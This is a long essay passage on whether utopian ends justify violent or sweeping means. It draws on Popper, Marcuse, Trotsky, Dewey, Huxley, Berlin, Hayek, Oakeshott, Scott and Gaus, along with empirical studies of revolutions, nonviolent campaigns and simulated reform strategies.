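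Popper himself had trouble distinguishing piecemeal from utopian engineering. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal while he was writing *The Open Society*. He knew less than we do about their results, and the Soviet Union was then fighting Hitler. But a warning about utopian engineering is of little use if people can recognise the danger only after it has caused a famine.

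### Violence in the existing order

Popper's Marxist critics thought he should have compared utopian violence with the violence that people already suffer, rather than with peaceful reform. Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher who had fled the Nazis, reviewed Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959). He questioned the link between political violence and theories about society as a whole, and argued that destructive tendencies had also grown under pluralistic institutions and gradual policies. If the violence came from the basic structure of society, he thought, people might have to change that structure to end it.

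The history of abolition supports part of this. In late 1831, while Parliament was still debating what to do, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled, and the authorities executed more than 300. Slavery itself depended on whipping and the threat of death for as long as it lasted. An assessment of whether the reform was peaceful should include the violence of those years.

This does not show that a revolution would have done less harm. A revolution may replace a violent order with an equally violent one, and the people who suffer in the fighting are often not those who gained from the old order. The comparison also has to include how likely each course is to succeed. Marcuse called all terror a crime against humanity, but he thought it had sometimes served to preserve an old order and sometimes to overthrow one.

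Marcuse also thought that capitalism, and especially fascism, had driven Soviet policy under Stalin, and that this policy could be explained without a philosophy of social wholes. On this view, the Soviet Union was partly a case of Schmookler's parable, a society that armed and industrialised under threat. But foreign danger explains the rush to build steelworks better than it explains the purges. Stalin purged three of his five marshals shortly before the war, which weakened the country's defences. He also had Nikolai Bukharin shot and Leon Trotsky murdered, both communists with their own ideas about the road to socialism. These killings fit Popper's prediction that utopians will crush their competitors, but they also fit an ordinary struggle for power in which the blueprint was mainly an excuse.

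Both critics denied that Marx was a utopian. Marcuse pointed out that Marx had only briefly outlined the institutions socialism would need at the start, and had never called it an ideal society. He complained that "utopian" had become a term of political abuse, which people with an interest in the status quo applied to feasible changes. Cornforth said that Marxists begin with an analysis of how owners exploit workers, and use it to work out how to end the exploitation. In his view, they attacked concrete miseries, as Popper wanted, and supported every useful reform along the way.

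This is a reasonable defence of Marx, but it weakens Popper's argument less than it seems to. A movement can lack a picture of the final society and still be certain of its direction. If its leaders believe that history has only one acceptable next stage, they have the same reason to silence people who would lead in another direction. But this also counts against Popper's advice, because revolutionaries can describe their enemies as a concrete evil and remove them by very direct means.

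### Who may use force in defence?

Popper hated violence but was not a pacifist. He thought that reasonable discussion is impossible with "a man who prefers shooting you to being convinced by you". The Moriori council faced such men when it offered to share its land with armed invaders. Popper concluded that an open society must not tolerate the intolerant without limit, or it will destroy both itself and tolerance. He also thought it needs national and international institutions that can distinguish aggression from resistance to it. His open society therefore has to plan for its enemies, as Aristotle demanded of Phaleas.

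Defence is a difficult case for Popper's rule about generations. The soldiers who died fighting Hitler gave up their lives partly for people not yet born. Popper could answer that they were also protecting their contemporaries from an evil that had already arrived, so they were not merely a means to somebody's future happiness. That difference matters, but less so when a government asks for sacrifices to prevent an attack that may never come.

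Popper also allowed for revolution. In a passage from *The Open Society* that Cornforth quoted, he accepted violence against a tyranny that makes peaceful reform impossible, provided the violence aims only to make such reform possible. Cornforth claimed that communists wanted much the same, and would use force only if the ruling class used it first, to take away democratic rights or to block the decisions of an elected socialist government. He cited an 1880 letter in which Marx wrote that British workers already had the legal power to avoid a violent revolution, if they learned to use it. Popper had called this readiness to fight a "violent attitude". Cornforth replied that every democracy that keeps a police force has the same attitude.

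In principle, both men permitted force in defence of democratic rights, but they disagreed about who was attacking whom. In the same discussion, Cornforth wrote that the "freedom fighters" of Hungary "ran amok" in 1956. Some of them did lynch members of the secret police. But the Hungarians had risen against a one-party dictatorship, and the Soviet army killed some 2,500 people in crushing the uprising. Cornforth also believed that popular organisations controlled Soviet economic planning. Someone who believes this can see the Soviet intervention as protecting democracy, so his rule about defensive force will not restrain him.

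Popper's rule depends on the same judgement, so anyone who applies it can make the same kind of mistake. Cornelissen notes that Popper wrote as though the friends of the open society had to unite against its enemies, which is awkward for someone who recommended listening to opponents. But Popper wanted institutions to decide who the aggressor was, because he thought nobody is a good judge in his own case. An elected government that calls its critics enemies has to face a court, a free press and the next election. The Hungarians of 1956 had no such protection, and no international police force came to help them.

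## Can a good end justify the means of reaching it?

Popper predicted that people who follow a blueprint for a whole society will come to use violence. Whether a good enough society would justify that violence is a separate question. Suppose a new government is building such a society, and a newspaper editor is turning people against it. The ministers consider having him convicted of treason he did not commit.

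A government that frames an innocent editor to help build a good society is open to three separate objections. Framing him may be wrong even if it works. It may also change what the government ends up building, since prosecutors and judges who have convicted one innocent man on orders can easily convict another. And the editor will certainly go to prison for a good society that may never be built.

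Each of these objections needs its own answer. Better evidence that the plan would succeed would make the ministers' gamble look more reasonable, but it would not weaken the editor's complaint. Framing him would still wrong him even if the ministers could do it without corrupting the courts.

### Trotsky and Dewey

In 1937 the American philosopher John Dewey went to Mexico to chair an inquiry into the charges that Stalin's prosecutors had made against Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army in the Russian civil war and was now in exile. *John Dewey's Encounter with Leon Trotsky* (Public Seminar, 2014) describes the trip. The inquiry cleared Trotsky, but many of Stalin's critics still thought that the terror had grown out of principles Trotsky shared. He answered them in 1938 in *Their Morals and Ours*.

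Trotsky accepted that only the end can justify the means, but added that the end needs justifying too. His own end was to increase human power over nature and abolish the power of people over one another. He held that whatever really leads to the liberation of mankind is permissible, but denied that this allowed everything, because some methods cannot liberate anyone. He ruled out setting some workers against others, trying to make the masses happy without their participation, and teaching them to worship leaders. He also ruled out false trials, which he thought could only prolong the rule of Stalin's clique. He opposed assassinating individual officials, because an assassin cannot replace a mass movement, but he thought that blowing up General Franco and his staff during a civil war would be entirely expedient.

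Dewey (1938), in *On Their Morals and Ours*, agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means, but objected that Trotsky did not examine them. Dewey distinguished the end-in-view, the outcome people have in mind when they act, from the outcome that actually follows. He thought the saying that the end justifies the means has a bad name because people let the end-in-view excuse what they do and then stop checking what their actions cause.

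Trotsky had written that revolutionary morality deduces its rules from the laws of social development, and above all from the class struggle. Dewey compared this to a doctor who believes that a law of biology reveals the only route to health, and so sees no need to study more patients. Dewey thought class struggle might be a good way to liberate people, but its supporters had to show this from what it had done. They also had to choose among many ways of conducting the struggle, and they could not deduce that choice from a law of history. Dewey concluded that Trotsky had avoided one kind of absolutism by adopting another.

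Trotsky was too busy to write the reply he wanted to make, according to Novack (1965).

Dewey's criticism is a little too sweeping. When Trotsky rejected assassination, he appealed to experience as well as theory, as Dewey wanted. He was less willing to test his own record against experience. In March 1921 the sailors of the Kronstadt naval base, once among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters, rebelled and demanded free elections to the soviets, or workers' councils. Trotsky was commissar for war when the Red Army crushed the rebellion. His own list of forbidden means should have made him doubt that decision. Victor Serge, who had served the early Soviet regime and later opposed Stalin, went further than Trotsky. His *Unpublished Manuscript on Their Morals and Ours*, written in 1940, acknowledged that early Bolshevism already contained the germs of Stalinism.

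### Is anything forbidden whatever it achieves?

Neither Trotsky's principle nor Dewey's treats the editor's innocence as a reason in itself against a false trial. If such a trial really did help to liberate mankind, Trotsky's principle would permit it. Dewey would have demanded much better evidence that it helped, but he too rejected any morality based on eternal truths, so enough evidence might have satisfied him.

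Trotsky's best argument against fixed prohibitions was based on war. He wrote that anyone who wanted to defeat Franco had to accept a civil war, and that modern weapons made it impossible to fight one without killing old people and children. He also argued that people could not fight a war without lying. In February 1938, for example, the Spanish Republic's government deceived journalists and its own citizens to protect a session of parliament from bombers.

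Few people would condemn that lie, so "never lie" is too strict a rule. But the example does not show that every absolute rule is too strict. Most of the citizens the government deceived would have approved if they had known the reason, whereas the editor would never approve of being convicted of a crime he did not commit. Someone can therefore accept wartime deception and still hold that nobody may frame an innocent person to improve the lives of others.

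Extreme cases are harder. If the false conviction would certainly prevent a famine, many people who believe in such a rule would hesitate to follow it. They could say that the rule gives way only when the alternative is catastrophic. That is reasonable, but it tempts people to describe their opponents as a catastrophe, and the ministers would no doubt say that the editor was about to destroy the country.

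### How means change the end

The English novelist Aldous Huxley, a pacifist, thought that bad means fail to achieve even what their users want. In *Ends and Means*, Huxley (1937) argued that "the means employed determine the nature of the ends produced". Violence makes its victims resentful, provokes them to strike back, and makes its users more willing to use it again. Only later acts of justice and goodwill can repair the damage, and people who have long been violent find such acts harder.

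Huxley's main example was the French Revolution. The political theorist Harold Laski had written that the republic would have perished without the iron dictatorship of the Jacobins, the radical party that ruled during the Terror. Huxley replied that the dictatorship itself destroyed the republic by causing foreign war and then military rule. But France had declared war on Austria in April 1792, more than a year before the Jacobins took control, and Napoleon seized power five years after they fell. Laski could reasonably answer that war had produced the dictatorship.

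Huxley also admitted an exception. Conquerors who exterminate their victims completely, he wrote, are free to begin afresh. He called this abominable, and it is, because of what the conquerors do to the people they kill. But his argument about results cannot explain why it is wrong, since he had just conceded that the conquerors might get the society they wanted.

A habit of violence is hard to observe, but means can also alter an end in more specific ways. For example, institutions created for an emergency may outlast it. In December 1917 the Bolsheviks founded a political police force, the Cheka, whose name comes from the Russian for "Extraordinary Commission". Under a series of new names, it outlasted the civil war, Lenin and Stalin, and it survived as the KGB until 1991. The staff of such a police force want to keep their jobs and can always look for new enemies.

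This does not always happen. Britain made everyone carry an identity card in 1939, and the police went on asking for the cards after the war. Judges criticised the practice in 1951, after a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card, and the government abolished the cards the next year. Britain still had independent courts and competitive elections that could end an emergency, while the Bolsheviks had got rid of theirs.

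Harsh methods may also change who is in charge. Suppose a tenth of a movement's members are ruthless, and at each level they are twice as likely as the rest to be promoted because they will do jobs that others refuse. After five promotions, the ratio of ruthless members to others rises from 1:9 to 32:9, so ruthless people hold 78 per cent of the top posts. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Trotsky described something similar when he complained that Stalin's bureaucracy had renewed the party by executing revolutionaries and recruiting careerists. He blamed a reaction against the revolution, but the revolution had created the powerful posts that the careerists wanted.

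Opponents also learn from how reformers treat those who surrender. Suppose a landowner has an estate worth 100 and can keep half of it by accepting a land reform. If he fights, he has a 30 per cent chance of keeping everything and otherwise loses it all. Fighting is worth 30 to him on average and the reform is worth 50, so he gives in. But if the reformers have just shot the landowners who surrendered in the next province, giving in is worth nothing to him, so he fights, and the reformers take his resistance as proof that they had to be harsh.

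### Berlin and the missing omelette

Huxley thought that the prophets, from Isaiah to Marx, had agreed for nearly three thousand years on a future of liberty, peace, justice and brotherly love, and that people disagreed only about how to reach it. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected to the goal itself. In *On the Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he argued that the things people value most cannot all exist together in full. "Total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs", so a society has to limit the freedom of the strong to protect the weak. Strict justice conflicts with mercy, and spontaneity with careful planning. A believer in utopia might reply that these conflicts will disappear in a perfect world, but Berlin answered that "liberty" and "justice" would then no longer mean what we mean by them. He concluded that a final harmony of all good things is incoherent as well as unattainable.

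For people whom philosophy does not persuade, he added the practical difficulty that every solution creates new problems. Children who have the freedom and comfort their grandparents longed for soon forget the old evils and face the problems that the solutions created. Nobody can plan for consequences so far ahead.

Berlin thought that belief in a final harmony was dangerous because it seems to justify any sacrifice. He compared the harmony to an omelette: if it would make mankind happy for ever, its cooks may break any number of eggs. But he warned that they break the eggs and get used to breaking them, while "the omelette remains invisible". He quoted the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who had similarly warned that an infinitely remote end is a trap. Herzen wanted people to have something nearer for their efforts, at least a labourer's wage or some pleasure in the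 work.

The argument about conflicting values is persuasive against perfection, but many utopian designs do not need perfection. A society could sensibly limit the freedom of the strong to harm the weak, still face hard choices, and be far better than any that exists now. Berlin praised utopias for expanding people's sense of what is possible, but he objected to using them as guides to conduct.

His warning against unlimited sacrifice also needs more support than the claim that a perfect society is impossible. An imperfect society that ten billion people would enjoy for a thousand years might still seem worth almost any sacrifice today. People can justify terrible acts to themselves by a goal that is enormous but short of perfect, and a small group might do so if it thought it could secure the whole future by acting alone with a powerful AI system.

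### A certain cost for an uncertain gain

A plan with a good end can be expected to do more harm than good even if no single stage looks especially risky. Suppose a plan is certain to do 4 units of harm and will do 10 units of good if all five of its stages succeed. Each stage has a 0.8 probability of succeeding once the earlier ones have. The probability that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the expected good is about 3.3 units, which is less than the 4 units of harm.

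Small errors in estimating the chance of success can change the answer, and nobody can tell 80 per cent from 90 before a revolution. The plan breaks even if each stage has an 83 per cent chance of success. Planners who put the figure at 90 per cent would expect a gain of 5.9 and go ahead with confidence.

Changing when people pay the costs and receive the benefits can make the plan worthwhile, even if no stage becomes more likely to succeed. If people pay 0.8 at the start of each stage and stop at the first failure, they spend 2.7 on average. If each successful stage brings a benefit of 2 that people keep even when later stages fail, the expected gain rises to 5.4.

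| How the plan works | Expected cost | Expected gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everything first, benefit only at the end | 4.0 | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| Pay by stages and stop at a failure, benefit only at the end | 2.7 | 3.3 | +0.6 |
| Pay everything first, benefit from each stage | 4.0 | 5.4 | +1.4 |
| Pay by stages and stop at a failure, benefit from each stage | 2.7 | 5.4 | +2.7 |

When a plan is carried out in stages, the benefit from each stage is what Herzen called the labourer's wage. Stopping in time is hard because somebody has to admit that a stage has failed. Popper warned that planners who silence their critics may never learn of the failure. They may also fear what will happen to them if they give up power.

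Raising the prize has a much larger effect than any of these changes. If success were worth 10,000, the expected gain would be about 3,277, and the plan would seem to justify a sacrifice of 3,000. Planners can therefore make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile just by describing a grander end, so a sensible critic will ask for evidence about the size of the prize as well as the odds.

Expected values also don't show who is harmed and who benefits. The totals would be the same if the harm fell entirely on peasants and the benefit went to the grandchildren of officials. Even a plan with a large positive total can treat people unjustly, and the peasants would have the same kind of complaint as the editor.

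### What follows a violent revolution?

Autocracies born of violent social revolution have tended to outlast other autocracies, which is evidence against the idea that violence simply ruins whatever it creates. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way (2022) identified 20 autocracies, from a list of 355 since 1900, that came from a social revolution. They defined this as a mass movement from outside the state overthrowing the old regime by violence and then transforming society by force. Of these revolutionary regimes, 71 per cent survived for thirty years or more, compared with 19 per cent of the other autocracies. Those figures correspond to about 1.1 per cent of revolutionary regimes collapsing each year, against 5.4 per cent of the rest.

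In their explanation, new revolutionary governments make enemies by seizing property, attacking churches or trying to export their revolution. Of the 20 revolutions, 17 led to a civil or foreign war. Some of these wars destroyed the new regime. The Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919 lasted less than five months, and Vietnam's army drove out the Khmer Rouge. The governments that survived the fighting had united leaders, a loyal army and secret police, and no strong rivals left in society. Revolutionary governments that moderated their plans to avoid a war, as Bolivia's did after 1952, tended to be less stable later.

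The Soviet case fits fairly well with the idea that means shape ends. The revolutionaries had promised people freedom, but the institutions that won the civil war and survived it were armies and secret police forces. Marxists had expected the state to wither away. The Soviet state lasted seventy-four years without moving in that direction, so its durability is no evidence that the violence achieved its purpose.

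Levitsky and Way report that all 20 regimes were authoritarian, but they picked them from a list of autocracies, so a revolution that led straight to democracy could not have appeared in their sample. They also argue that authoritarian rule is likely because attacks on powerful people's property or way of life meet fierce resistance, and overcoming it takes more coercion than a liberal democracy can use. The sample is also small, and the movements that won may already have been unusually disciplined before the wars credited with making them disciplined.

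Another large study compared how often violent and nonviolent campaigns succeed. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth had set out to show that violence works better, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019). She and Maria Stephan spent two years collecting data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or free a territory. Stephan and Chenoweth reported in 2008 that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

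They expanded this work into a book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, in 2011. Their main explanation is that far more people can take part in a strike or a boycott than in a guerrilla war, which demands physical strength and a willingness to kill. The abstract of the 2008 article, also titled *Why Civil Resistance Works*, adds that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to win over soldiers and officials, while armed ones give a government an excuse to hit back. The book also reports that five years after a successful campaign, the chance that the country was a democracy was 57 per cent if the campaign had been nonviolent and under 6 per cent if it had been violent.

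A common objection, which appears in the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2016), is that people choose nonviolence only where they are likely to win anyway. Suppose weak governments give in to 70 per cent of campaigns and strong ones to 15 per cent, whatever methods the campaigners use. If 70 per cent of nonviolent campaigns face weak governments but only 20 per cent of violent ones do, the success rates will be 53.5 and 26 per cent. These are almost exactly the real figures, even though nonviolence has no effect in this example. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to rule this explanation out by controlling for the strength and type of government, and some of the successful campaigns they studied faced very repressive governments, but nobody can measure everything that made a government ready to fall.

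The division between violent and nonviolent campaigns is also imprecise. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that many campaigns classed as nonviolent included riots, and they found that rioting sometimes helped bring about democratic reform. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 per cent had succeeded since 2010, perhaps because governments had learned how to deal with them. Violent campaigns had done worse, at 8 per cent.

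The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Violent campaigns lose more often than nonviolent ones, but the few that win and then remake society by force can produce dictatorships that last for generations. That should worry anyone who wants the free society that many of these movements promised, though it might encourage someone whose aim is to stay in power.

### Defence, and the cost of doing nothing

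The Second World War severely tested Huxley's argument in *Ends and Means*. He had written that defending democracy against fascism would inevitably turn democracy into fascism, because modern war requires absolute power at the centre. Britain did postpone its elections, censor newspapers and intern thousands of foreigners without trial. The United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them US citizens. But Americans held a presidential election in 1944, and British voters removed Winston Churchill in 1945. West Germany, Italy and Japan all became democracies after their defeat. Huxley could have credited the generous treatment they received afterwards, since he thought only such acts could repair the effects of violence. But the Allies could not have rebuilt those countries as democracies without first winning the war.

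Trotsky made the moral case for defence by arguing that a slave owner who uses cunning and violence to put a person in chains is not the equal of a slave who uses them to break free. That is surely right, but he used it to justify too much. In 1919 he had issued a decree allowing the Bolsheviks to hold army officers' families hostage in case the officers changed sides. He took full responsibility for it, said it had led to hardly any executions, and claimed that greater severity from the beginning would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. Nobody can check that claim. The officers' families had not put anyone in chains, so the slave's right to fight the slave owner does not justify threatening them.

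The revolution in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, is a better example of what people can lose by refusing to fight. About half a million people were enslaved there when they began to rebel in 1791, and nobody with power was offering them freedom by gradual reform. They won it in 1793 and kept it by defeating an army that Napoleon sent in 1802. The war put generals in power, and several of them forced people back to work on the plantations. In 1804, with the war already won, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of most of the remaining French inhabitants, including women and children. But slavery never returned. Someone can condemn the massacre, regret the military rule, and still think that the rebels were right to revolt.

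Berlin would probably have agreed. He thought the first duty of public life is to avoid extremes of suffering, and he accepted that revolutions, wars and even assassinations may be necessary in desperate situations. But he insisted that people remember how seldom such measures have the effects they expect.

The assessment of the staged plan changes once it includes the harm of doing nothing. Suppose success would also end an evil that will otherwise do 3 units of harm, and failure would leave that evil in place. Success is then worth 13, the expected gain is about 4.3, and the plan is better than inaction by about 0.3. But suppose a modest reform would do 1 unit of harm and reliably remove half of the evil. The reform is better than inaction by 0.5, so it also beats the plan. The rebels of Saint-Domingue had no such reform available. Revolutionaries who do have one need to compare their plan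 with it as well as with doing nothing.

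## Can anyone know enough to redesign a whole society?

To choose between a revolution and a modest reform, people have to estimate what each would achieve. They can often predict the effects of a hospital or a land tax fairly well. But several twentieth-century writers argued that nobody could predict the effects of a plan to remake a whole society, however honest and gentle the planners were.

### Facts that never reach the planner

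Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind ever has all the facts needed to plan how a society uses its resources. He granted that if one mind knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic. But many of these facts concern a particular time and place, such as an idle machine, a ship about to leave half empty, or spare stock in a warehouse. The people who know such things may have no reason to report them, and the ship would leave before a report reached the capital.

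Officials can't solve this by collecting statistics, because counting things requires treating them as alike. A table may show that a tenth of the country's lorries are idle, but not which lorry could collect a farmer's tomatoes before they rot.

Hayek thought that prices do much to coordinate people who each know only a little about the economy. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else. The makers of the substitutes then get more customers and adjust too. Hardly any of these people need to know that a mine has closed. Hayek even quoted Trotsky, who had written that economic accounting is unthinkable without market relations.

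This is a strong argument against planning a large economy from the centre, but it does not apply to every utopian design. Six hundred islanders can run a storehouse without prices, because they know one another and can see when the fish is running out. Carens's design keeps the market and its prices, and equalises incomes through taxes. Prices also leave out damage that nobody has to pay for, such as when a factory poisons a river that nobody owns.

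Faster computers help mainly with the part of the problem that Hayek called logic. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that large firms already plan successfully on a huge scale. Their argument weakens Hayek's objection, since a shop's till can now report each sale as it happens. But Walmart buys from outside suppliers at market prices, and it loses customers to its rivals when it guesses wrong, so its success doesn't show that a planner could manage without prices or rivals. Computers also can't use facts that people keep to themselves. For example, a factory manager who expects a harder target next year has a reason to hide how much the factory could produce.

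### Skills that nobody can write down

Other knowledge never reaches the planner because the people who have it can't put it into words. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott distinguished technical knowledge, which people can turn into rules, from practical knowledge, which they can't. Falck's *Romanticism in Politics* repeats his examples of driving manuals and cookery books, which contain the technique of each activity but whose rules are useless to someone without the skill to interpret them. *The Roots of Conservatism* quotes Oakeshott's view that practical knowledge "exists only in practice" and that people can acquire it only as apprentices.

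A blueprint for a society, like a cookery book, leaves out knowledge that people gain only through practice. Its rules can require an assembly to hear both sides, but the chairman needs experience to judge when to let an angry speaker finish. If reformers abolish an old institution and write rules for a new one, they keep only the knowledge they managed to write down, and the rest is lost as the people who practised it retire and die.

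The Hutterites avoid this loss when they found a colony, because the families who move there take their habits with them. Twin Oaks was based on a novel instead and has still lasted, so a written plan can be good enough to start with if people are free to depart from it.

Oakeshott's argument explains why inherited practices are hard to replace, but it does not show that they are good. Jamaican planters, for example, had a great deal of practical knowledge about running slave estates. Oakeshott thought even Hayek's opposition to planning did not go far enough. A commentary from FEE, an American free-market foundation, quotes his complaint that a plan to resist all planning "belongs to the same style of politics" as the plans it opposes.

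### The planned villages of Tanzania

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James C. Scott described the harm governments can do when they act on a simplified picture of the people they rule. Officials need some simplification, because they can't tax land or vaccinate children without a register. Scott thought the danger arose when officials mistook the register for everything that mattered and had enough power to make people live in the way that was easiest to record.

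Tanzania was one of his main cases. Many rural Tanzanians lived in scattered homesteads close to their fields. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to move into villages, where they could farm partly in common and the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water. When too few people moved by choice, he made the move compulsory. Mapolu's *Tanzania* describes how, in 1973–74, the government began replacing the scattered settlements with large villages across the entire mainland countryside. Scott reports that officials moved at least 5 million people within about three years, and sometimes burned houses to stop people from returning.

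Officials often chose sites beside roads, which were easy to reach and inspect. According to Scott, about 60 per cent of the new villages were on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation, so many farmers had to walk a long way to usable fields.

Simple geometry shows how much this could matter. Suppose a village has 400 families who each farm 4 hectares. If all the surrounding land is good, their fields fit inside a circle with a radius of about 2.3 kilometres, and the average farmer walks 3 kilometres a day to the field and back. If only a quarter of the land will grow crops, the circle must have four times the area, and the average walk doubles to 6 kilometres. Both villages look equally convenient on a map in the capital, which also doesn't show the baboons and wild pigs that eat the crops while the farmers are at home.

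Food production fell, and Tanzania had to import large amounts of grain. Scott quotes Nyerere's remark that the 1.2 billion shillings spent on imported food would have bought a cow for every family. The move was not the only cause, because there was also a severe drought in those years.

The programme did achieve some of what Nyerere wanted. In *State Building in a Diverse Society*, Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues compared Tanzanians whose exposure to it varied with their age and place of birth. Decades later, those with more exposure identified more strongly with the nation and regarded the state as more legitimate. In an earlier version of the study, Carlitz and colleagues reported that this group was also more likely to marry across ethnic lines, but demanded less democratic accountability. The researchers think these effects came mainly from what the village schools taught.

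This contrast fits the objections from knowledge quite well, since a ministry can write one civics lesson for the whole country but can't choose one good place to plant maize.

### When half an ideal is worse than none

Planners who know exactly what the ideal looks like can still do harm by copying only part of it. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general version of this in 1956, in their theory of the second best. Suppose the best outcome requires several conditions at once. If one can't be met, meeting as many of the others as possible is not generally the best policy and may make things worse.

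In a simple example, each tonne of a chemical costs 20 to make and does 50 worth of damage to people downstream. Buyers value the first tonne at about 100, and each further tonne at 1 less. The best output is 30 tonnes, because the next tonne would be worth less than the 70 it costs in production and damage. Competing firms ignore the damage and make 80 tonnes. A single firm makes only 40, to keep the price high. The government could break up the monopoly, tax the pollution at 50 a tonne, or do both. The totals below are what the chemical is worth to buyers, minus production costs and damage.

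| | No pollution tax | Tax of 50 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 40 tonnes, total 400 | 15 tonnes, total 337.5 |
| Competing firms | 80 tonnes, total −800 | 30 tonnes, total 450 |

The ideal includes both competition and the tax, but adopting either one alone is worse than adopting neither. If the government can't break up the monopoly, the right tax is 20, which makes the single firm produce 30 tonnes. Officials who copied the ideal tax of 50 would make a mistake, even though they had worked out the ideal correctly.

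The same thing can happen with social institutions. The philosopher David Estlund imagines a society of very impartial people that does better without some kinds of compensation for victims of injustice, because claiming it encourages people to think selfishly. But abolishing such compensation in a society of ordinarily selfish people could be a disaster. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the point from policies to the abstract principles behind them.

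Changing everything together, as a utopian might propose, works only if every change succeeds. Otherwise it leaves a society with part of an ideal. But the theorem is also a problem for cautious reformers. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) stresses that a policy's effect depends on its context, and *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) criticises general rules for piecemeal improvement. A reformer who broke up the chemical monopoly because it was an obvious evil would poison the river. The main advantage of Popper's piecemeal engineering here is that people could see the dead fish, know what had changed, and add the tax.

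### The near hill and the distant mountain

Interactions between institutions also make Alexander's landscape, with its low hill and higher mountain, so hard to cross. The American philosopher Gerald Gaus developed a more exact version of this landscape in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He measured how just a society is separately from how closely its institutions resemble those of the ideal, because a society can move towards the ideal on one measure and away on the other.

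Gaus (2018), in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, imagines a society that has to organise public goods, private goods, incomes and employment. It can run each of these four areas by a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which makes 81 possible combinations. With ten areas there would be 59,049. The society now uses a bureaucracy for public goods and markets for everything else, and it scores 50 for justice. The ideal arrangement scores 100 and uses a democratic vote for everything except private goods, which it leaves to the market.

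Putting public goods to a vote would be a step towards this ideal. But while incomes still depend on the market, the rich might control the vote, and the score could fall to 40. Giving a bureaucracy control over incomes would be a step away from the ideal but might raise the score to 60. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice". It would not arise if each institution contributed to justice independently of the others, since every step towards the ideal would then be an improvement.

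An example with four numbers helps show what people need to know. Suppose today's society scores 40, a nearby reform would raise it to 45, the ideal scores 100, and the path to the ideal passes through 20. Reformers who accept only improvements stop at 45. On these figures, heading for the ideal looks attractive. If society spends thirty years at 20 on the way, people lose 750 points compared with the reform, but the ideal society makes up the loss in about 14 years. Even if the chance of arriving is only one in three, and society otherwise stays at 20, the average final score is about 47, compared with 45 for the reform.

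But the case for leaping depends on the ideal's score of 100, which is the least reliable of the four numbers. People can predict the effects of a nearby reform because most of their society would stay as it is, but they have little evidence about a very different society. Gaus expects them to revise their idea of the ideal drastically as they approach it. If the ideal turns out to score only 60, the same gamble has an average final score of 33, well below their starting score.

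Designers who choose the most promising of many uncertain options as their ideal will tend to overrate it, even if they are honest. If all 81 combinations really scored 45, and a designer's estimates of them had random errors with a standard deviation of 20, the combination that looked best would appear to score about 94.

Gaus's remedy is an open society in which people with different views of justice can learn from one another. An arrangement that looks remote to one group may seem a small change to another, whose members can explain how it would work. He admits that groups with very different views may also dismiss each other as lunatics. *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (2018) objects that his open society itself resembles the ideals he rejects, much as Oakeshott had objected to Hayek's plan against planning. Gaus replies that if the best available option counts as an ideal, then every attempt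 to choose the best option is a theory of the ideal.

### Do reformers have to stay on the hill?

Defenders of ideals can answer that piecemeal reform can leave a society stuck where no small change would improve it, even though a better society exists further away. Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) used a computer simulation in *Pursuing social progress* to find out how often this happens. Each simulated world was a grid of 33 by 33 possible societies, with similar societies next to each other. Each world had between 1 and 19 peaks, which are societies better than all their neighbours. Problem-solvers always moved to the best neighbouring society and stopped when none was better. Ideal-seekers considered only the three neighbours closest to the ideal and moved to the best of those.

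In the first experiment every society was possible. In the second, the researchers removed between 3 and 39 per cent of the societies at random, to represent combinations of institutions that could not work in practice.

| | Problem-solvers | Ideal-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the ideal, all societies possible | 35% | 100% |
| Reached the ideal, some societies impossible | 31% | 67% |
| Average final value of those who failed in the second experiment | 56% of the ideal | 37% of the ideal |
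| Stopped below their starting point in the second experiment | 0% | about 6% |

The defenders are right that reformers often get stuck. The figures for the second experiment also imply that ideal-seekers finished at about 79 per cent of the ideal's value on average, compared with 70 per cent for problem-solvers. But the ideal-seekers' failures were worse, and nearly a fifth of their steps made life worse. When about a third of the societies were impossible, only 39 per cent of ideal-seekers reached the ideal.

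These ideal-seekers also had an enormous advantage over real ones, because they knew exactly where the ideal was and it never moved. Partly for this reason, Hankins and colleagues describe their first experiment as extremely generous to the pursuit of ideals. The simulation therefore shows how useful a reliable ideal would be, but Hayek and Gaus doubt that anyone has one.

In *Utopophobia*, Estlund (2014) defends ideals in another way. Critics often dismiss an ideal because people will never live up to it, and he answers, "I never said they would." He will almost certainly never dance like a chicken during a lecture, he explains, but he could easily do it. If justice requires officials to stop giving jobs to their relatives, and they could stop but won't, the officials are at fault, not the standard.

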